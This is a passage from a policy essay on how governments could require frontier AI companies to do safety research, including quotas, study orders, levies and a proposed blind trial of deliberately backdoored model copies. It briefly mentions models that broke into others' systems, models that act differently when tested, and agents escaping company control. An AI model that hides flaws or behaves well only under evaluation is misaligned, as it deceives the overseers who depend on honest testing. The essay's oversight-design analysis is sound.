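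Anthropic also kept more control than its lack of a veto implies, because it could still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other researchers to see it.

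Outside review has already had some effect. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. No state or federal law required the review or the revision.

### How other developers compare

There is less evidence on the other companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside a company would escape its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that four competitors can submit to the same assessment, but they volunteered, so a company with more to hide could have stayed out.

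In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded from this work that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than examining one model at release. Most of the testing duties in the state laws apply when a developer releases a new model. The quarterly summaries of internal use under these laws are closer to what METR recommends, but the public does not see them and no outside evaluator has to check them.

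*The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that developers consistently report how their models score on tests of ability but leave most safety benchmarks blank. Developers may run their own safety tests or keep the results private, but the missing scores make it hard for outsiders to compare them. The essay also reports that in June 2026, METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself and was unable to get a result.

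Researchers have not agreed on what a good safety test is, so better enforcement of the current laws would not solve this problem. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report benchmark scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore worries that governments and companies are planning to verify claims about risk before anyone knows how to make those claims checkable.

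She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. They did so because their models had already broken into other people's systems.

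## What a research mandate for frontier AI would need

A government that wants more AI safety research could require companies to devote a minimum share of their spending to it, order them to answer specific questions, or charge them a levy to pay independent researchers. Companies could comply with any of these and still produce little, though in different ways.

### A spending quota

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

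A quota is easy to write into law but hard to audit, because some work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. A company could therefore relabel ordinary product development as safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can measure computing power and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from research that makes models more capable is harder.

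OpenAI set itself a quota in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. A second-hand summary of a later New Yorker investigation, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the share at 1% to 2%.

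OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company starts with 100 units and doubles its supply every year, it has 1,600 units after four years, and the promised 20 units are then 1.25% of the total.

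A legal quota could fix these faults by defining the base it is measured against, setting yearly amounts and penalizing shortfalls. Timing matters because early safety research can protect every later AI model. In Gan's model, a developer normally puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%. Customers get about 11.5% less service over 18 months. These figures depend on assumed risks and an assumed return on safety research, so they don't predict what a real quota would achieve.

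Even a well-drafted quota would let companies choose the topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine company papers on safety evaluations, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on how several AI systems behave together. The counts are old, but a company under a quota would still have reason to favor topics that help its products.

### Study orders and a research levy

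A study order lets the regulator choose the topic. It also makes relabelling harder, because the company has to answer a question rather than report how much it spent. But a company can still answer an easier question than the one in the order, for example by showing that a model refuses dangerous requests when the question was whether a skilled user could get around those refusals. It can also influence the question before the regulator writes it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that whoever defines a benchmark for dangerous progress defines what counts as dangerous. Developers supply most of the expertise and data for these benchmarks, so they can shape the content of a law that looks neutral.

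A levy would fund research by people who don't work for the companies. OpenAI has already voluntarily given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. A 1% levy on a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would raise $10 million every year.

Outside researchers would need more than money, because they often lack access to the newest models and the computing power to study them. OpenAI made this point when it announced the grant. If a levy didn't include a right of access, companies could decide who gets access and when, and researchers who wanted to keep theirs might avoid questions that could embarrass the companies. A committee like the Health Effects Institute's can stop funders from choosing the researchers, but it can't make companies give those researchers access to their models.

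| Design | What a company could relabel | How it could delay | How it could gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | Product work as safety research | Put most of the spending in the last year | Choose topics that help its products |
| Study order | An easier question as the one asked | Dispute the protocol or stall on access | Help write the question and the benchmark |
| Research levy | Free use of its models, valued at full price, as a cash contribution | Give researchers access only to old models | Favor researchers who are unlikely to criticize it |

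Study orders and a levy would work better together than separately. An order would set the question and guarantee access, and the levy would pay an outside team to design or repeat the study. A quota is the weakest of the three because a company can meet it without learning anything about the danger. It might still help by setting a minimum for broad research that nobody knows how to turn into a specific question.

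### The parts of a workable order

An order needs a written question and a measure of success that everyone knows in advance. The Takata order had no such measure. An AI order could require the company to measure how often a particular method detects a particular problem, and state what rate is good enough.

The deadline should be tied to a step the company wants to take, such as starting a large training run, using a new model widely inside the company or releasing it, because that is when regulators have the most leverage. Bengio and colleagues similarly propose requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. An order also needs a calendar date. Otherwise, a company could keep selling its current model and never do the study.

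If a company fails to deliver a required study, the default consequence should be that it can't use its next model until it does. Regulators hesitate to remove a product that people depend on, but nobody depends on an unreleased model. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month more than the old one, and the study costs $5 million. If the maximum fine were $1 million, as it is for a first violation in the three states, the company would save money by skipping the study. If it couldn't use the new model until it delivered the study, each month of delay would cost it 40 times as much as the study.

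A team from outside the company should design the study or repeat it. Bengio and colleagues say regulators should require companies to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of development, including access to a model's internal workings and the ability to train it further. The regulator should choose the team and pay it from a common fund, so that the team doesn't depend on the company.

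The results should be public, except for details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law (Anthropic, 2026) includes a useful test: a reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. The outside evaluator would also say whether the redactions were appropriate.

Finally, the regulator must be able to recognize bad studies and reject them. This takes staff who have run such experiments themselves, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet.

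### An example order on planted flaws

One useful question is whether a company's evaluations can find a flaw that someone has deliberately put into a model. The examiners know the right answer, so they can grade the company's work even though nobody knows how to measure safety in general. An order might read as follows:

- **Question:** What share of planted flaws do the company's pre-release evaluations detect?
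- **Method:** An outside team makes 60 copies of the company's newest model. It fine-tunes 30 of them, meaning that it trains them a little further, to give each a different hidden flaw. It fine-tunes the other 30 on harmless data.
- **Blind test:** The company runs evaluations that it described to the regulator beforehand and labels each copy flawed or clean. Nobody tells it how many copies have flaws.
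- **Success:** The company finds at least 27 of the 30 flawed copies and wrongly flags no more than three clean ones.
- **Deadline:** The company delivers its answers within 120 days, and before it puts its next more capable model into wide use inside or outside the company.
- **Default consequence:** The company can't put that next model into wide use until it delivers.
- **Publication:** The regulator publishes the method and the score, but withholds details of missed flaws that would help attackers.

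One flawed copy might write sound code but leave a security hole when a request mentions a certain bank. Another might behave well whenever it sees signs of a test.

The numbers are large enough to separate good evaluations from poor ones. If evaluations catch 95% of such flaws, they have about a 94% chance of finding at least 27 of the 30. If they catch only 70%, the chance is less than 1%. The limit on false alarms stops a company from passing by calling every copy flawed.

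**Delay.** The company might take two months to give the outside team access, then argue that some of the flaws are unrealistic. The order should set a date for each step and require the company to raise any objections before it sees results. The company might also avoid the deadline by releasing a series of small updates and calling none of them a new model. A definition in Anthropic's proposal would help, because it counts a release as significant if the model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

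The outside team could also be late. In that case, the rule should allow the regulator one short extension and require it to hire a replacement team. Letting the company proceed automatically would give it a reason to hinder the team, while blocking the company indefinitely would punish it for someone else's failure.

The company could weaken the study by putting its best staff on the trial and running far more tests than it does before an ordinary release. The regulator would need to compare the trial with the company's normal records and repeat it with little warning. Copies of the model would probably stay on the company's computers, because moving them elsewhere would risk theft, so company staff might also see the outside team's training data. Restricted storage and access logs would make that less likely, though inspectors would have to check them.

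The outside team could also make the trial too easy. Suppose it plants only six kinds of flaw, each in five nearly identical versions, and the company's evaluations catch either all five versions of a kind or none. The trial then amounts to six tests instead of 30. Evaluations that catch 70% of kinds would pass about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% if all 30 flaws differ. Before the trial, another team should try to find the flaws with simple public tests, and the outside team should replace any that are obvious.

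Suppose the company finds only 18 of the 30 flaws. It should lose the right to rely on those evaluations as its main evidence of safety. Until it improved them and passed a new trial with different flaws, it would have to limit what the new model could do or monitor it more closely. If it could not make those safeguards adequate, the regulator should be able to keep the model out of wide use. Fines should apply to late or dishonest work, not to low scores, because fining a low score would give every company a reason to weaken the study.

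Readers could also use the score to judge how much a clean evaluation means. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and evaluations wrongly flag 10% of sound models. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 2.3% if evaluations catch 60% of flaws, and to 0.6% if they catch 90%.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Fine-tuning can produce narrow habits, whereas a flaw that develops during the main training might affect everything a model does. An evaluation that misses simple planted flaws would probably miss subtler natural ones too, but one that finds the planted flaws could still fail in practice.

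### What is harder in AI

Drug regulators can count deaths and heart attacks, but there is no agreed measure of a model's alignment. Khan notes that the field also lacks accepted ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A law that required companies to prove a model "aligned" would mostly lead to arguments about what the word means. Early orders should instead require companies to test the measuring tools. Tools can fail these tests, as half of those that the opioid makers had to develop did, but regulators would at least learn which evidence not to trust.

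Bengio and colleagues point out that tests are also limited because they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after more training. They also warn that an advanced model might behave differently under evaluation, and unlike Volkswagen's software, it could learn to do so without anyone intending it. The equivalent of a road test would be to examine a model's internal workings and records of its ordinary work. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI now monitors everything its Astra model does during a task, including its written reasoning. Such records could supply the data for a study, if outsiders could check that they were complete.

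Required drug studies often take years, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a two-year study of one model would describe a product that hardly anyone still used. The regulator should therefore order research on methods that a company uses across successive models, with a short repeat for each major release. Some questions will still take years to answer, such as whether people can supervise AI systems that do most of the research on their successors. For these, the regulator could require useful interim results before each release, much as the FDA can now require confirmatory trials to start before approval.

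A release deadline also comes too late if the danger arises during internal use, for example when staff give a new model access to sensitive systems or use it to build the next one. Lehane reports that OpenAI made Astra pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Such a checkpoint is therefore practical for at least one large developer, though the company sets the passing standard itself.

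The overlap between safety and capability research makes spending hard to classify, and it can also create risk. A study of why a model gives wrong answers might make the model more honest and also better at designing weapons. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share of safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. A regulator can't avoid the overlap completely, but it can favor studies that mainly test or monitor models, and it can require a new risk assessment when an ordered study produces a method that makes models much more capable.

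### Three federal proposals from 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) each published a plan for a federal law. OpenAI announced its plan in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, and Khan quotes and criticizes most of its provisions. ARI's plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, as quoted by Khan | ARI |
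|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that take over 10²⁵ operations to train, with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | The most capable models, with no numerical threshold | Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training |
| Who examines the models | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | CAISI before public release, plus a yearly outside audit | Government examiners, with accredited private ones later |
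| Who sets the safety standard | Mostly the developer, in its own safety framework | CAISI, working with developers | The regulator, which can't lower safety margins |
| Can the government stop a model? | Yes, under several optional designs | No | Yes, through emergency orders and penalties |
| Models used only inside the company | Risk reports cover those that are substantially riskier than public models | Periodic outside assessments | The same rules as for public models |
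| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal | Override on frontier safety | Leave states free to be stricter |

OpenAI's plan has the weakest default consequence. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, but the developer could ignore its advice. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could still be liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule binds companies least when the agency is most overworked, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

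Anthropic's plan comes closer to enforcing a study requirement. One of its options would let an agency stop a developer from deploying further models if a required report was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time and access. But an optional safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency would have to rely on an evaluator that the developer might have chosen, unless the government adopted another option and assigned evaluators at random.

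A bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress seems to have gone less far. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. If that description is complete, the government could not block a model just because a study was missing. It would first need evidence of danger, much like the EPA under the 1976 chemicals law, even though the missing study might be the only source of that evidence. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic said it would revise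 the bill.

ARI's plan gives the regulator the most control. Government examiners would check whether a company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, and private examiners could never take over the second task. If a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. This puts much of the burden of uncertainty on the company. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

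None of the three plans gives the regulator an express power to order a study of an open question. They mainly require companies to use and explain the tests they already have, and ARI says it chose its list of risks with developers' current testing abilities in mind. Both ARI and OpenAI expect methods to improve, but neither plan requires a particular company to develop a missing method by a set date. Congress could fairly easily add the power to order studies to ARI's plan, which already provides for examiners and gives companies a reason to cooperate.

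### What Congress has considered

Senators discussed something close to a study order in September 2026. They were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

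*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would give the new regulator 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing the verifiers, according to a summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

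The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would be the best basis for study orders. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Both powers would be more useful if CAISI could also order the research needed to set sensible limits. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, by which time companies will probably have replaced their current models several times.

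The executive branch already has informal leverage over releases. ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. But a company can't prepare a study if the government won't say what it wants to know. If the government put its question and the pass mark in writing, its use of this leverage would be more predictable and more likely to produce research.

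### Objections to an AI mandate

Safety rules can cost small companies more than large ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that OpenAI asked for duties that rich laboratories already carry out, while a smaller company might have to build a new department. Limiting the mandate to the largest developers would solve most of this problem. Rep. Obernolte's office made the same argument for limiting the FRONTIER Act to companies with large research budgets. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $5 million trial of planted flaws would take 0.5% of the budget, while Bengio and colleagues' quota would take a third. An order could do more harm by delaying a release, which hurts customers as well as the company. That is a reason to order only a few important studies and to set short deadlines for the regulator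 too.

A mandate might also produce paperwork instead of knowledge. The record gives good grounds for this worry, and CSIS found that the state AI measures that became law were the modest ones that resembled existing industry practice. A blind trial is harder to pass with paperwork because the result depends on whether the company finds the planted flaws. But companies would learn to pass any trial that stayed the same for years, so the regulator would have to keep changing the flaws and drop questions that no longer produced new knowledge.

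Lehane supports mandatory American rules and compatible international standards, but warns that badly designed federal rules could drive innovation overseas. A company would gain little by moving if the order applied to every model offered in the United States, wherever the company trained it. The European Union already uses this approach. It works less well for a model that a foreign company uses only internally, or for one whose files anyone can download.

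The shortage of expertise is a more serious problem. Khan reports that one House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects skilled staff to be a tighter constraint than computing power. Most people who can judge a frontier study work for the companies or could earn much more there. The Next Web reports that enforcement of the EU's AI Act depends on a team of 36 people.

The small number of companies would make oversight easier. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government staff could assess them directly, which might be faster than creating an industry of private auditors. ARI proposes putting standing teams in each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. It would also rotate examiners and restrict moves between the government and the companies. A regulator with 50 good researchers could probably supervise a few orders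 a year if outside teams did most of the experiments. It could not supervise dozens, so it would have to choose its questions carefully.

In the United States, companies could also argue that an order violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make them speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements. Courts have been less willing to let states make companies discuss contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

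An order to run an experiment and send the data to a regulator mainly governs what a company does, so it should be easier to defend in court than an order to publish an opinion. The number of planted flaws a company found is also a fact, even if people disagree about what it implies. A rule like the one in OpenAI's plan, under which companies would explain why their remaining risks were appropriately managed, would be harder to defend. To reduce the legal risk, Congress could have the outside team write the report and the regulator publish it, so that the company supplied access and data but did not have to endorse the conclusion. A court might still object if the order forced the company to reveal trade secrets or gave the regulator too much freedom to choose its targets.
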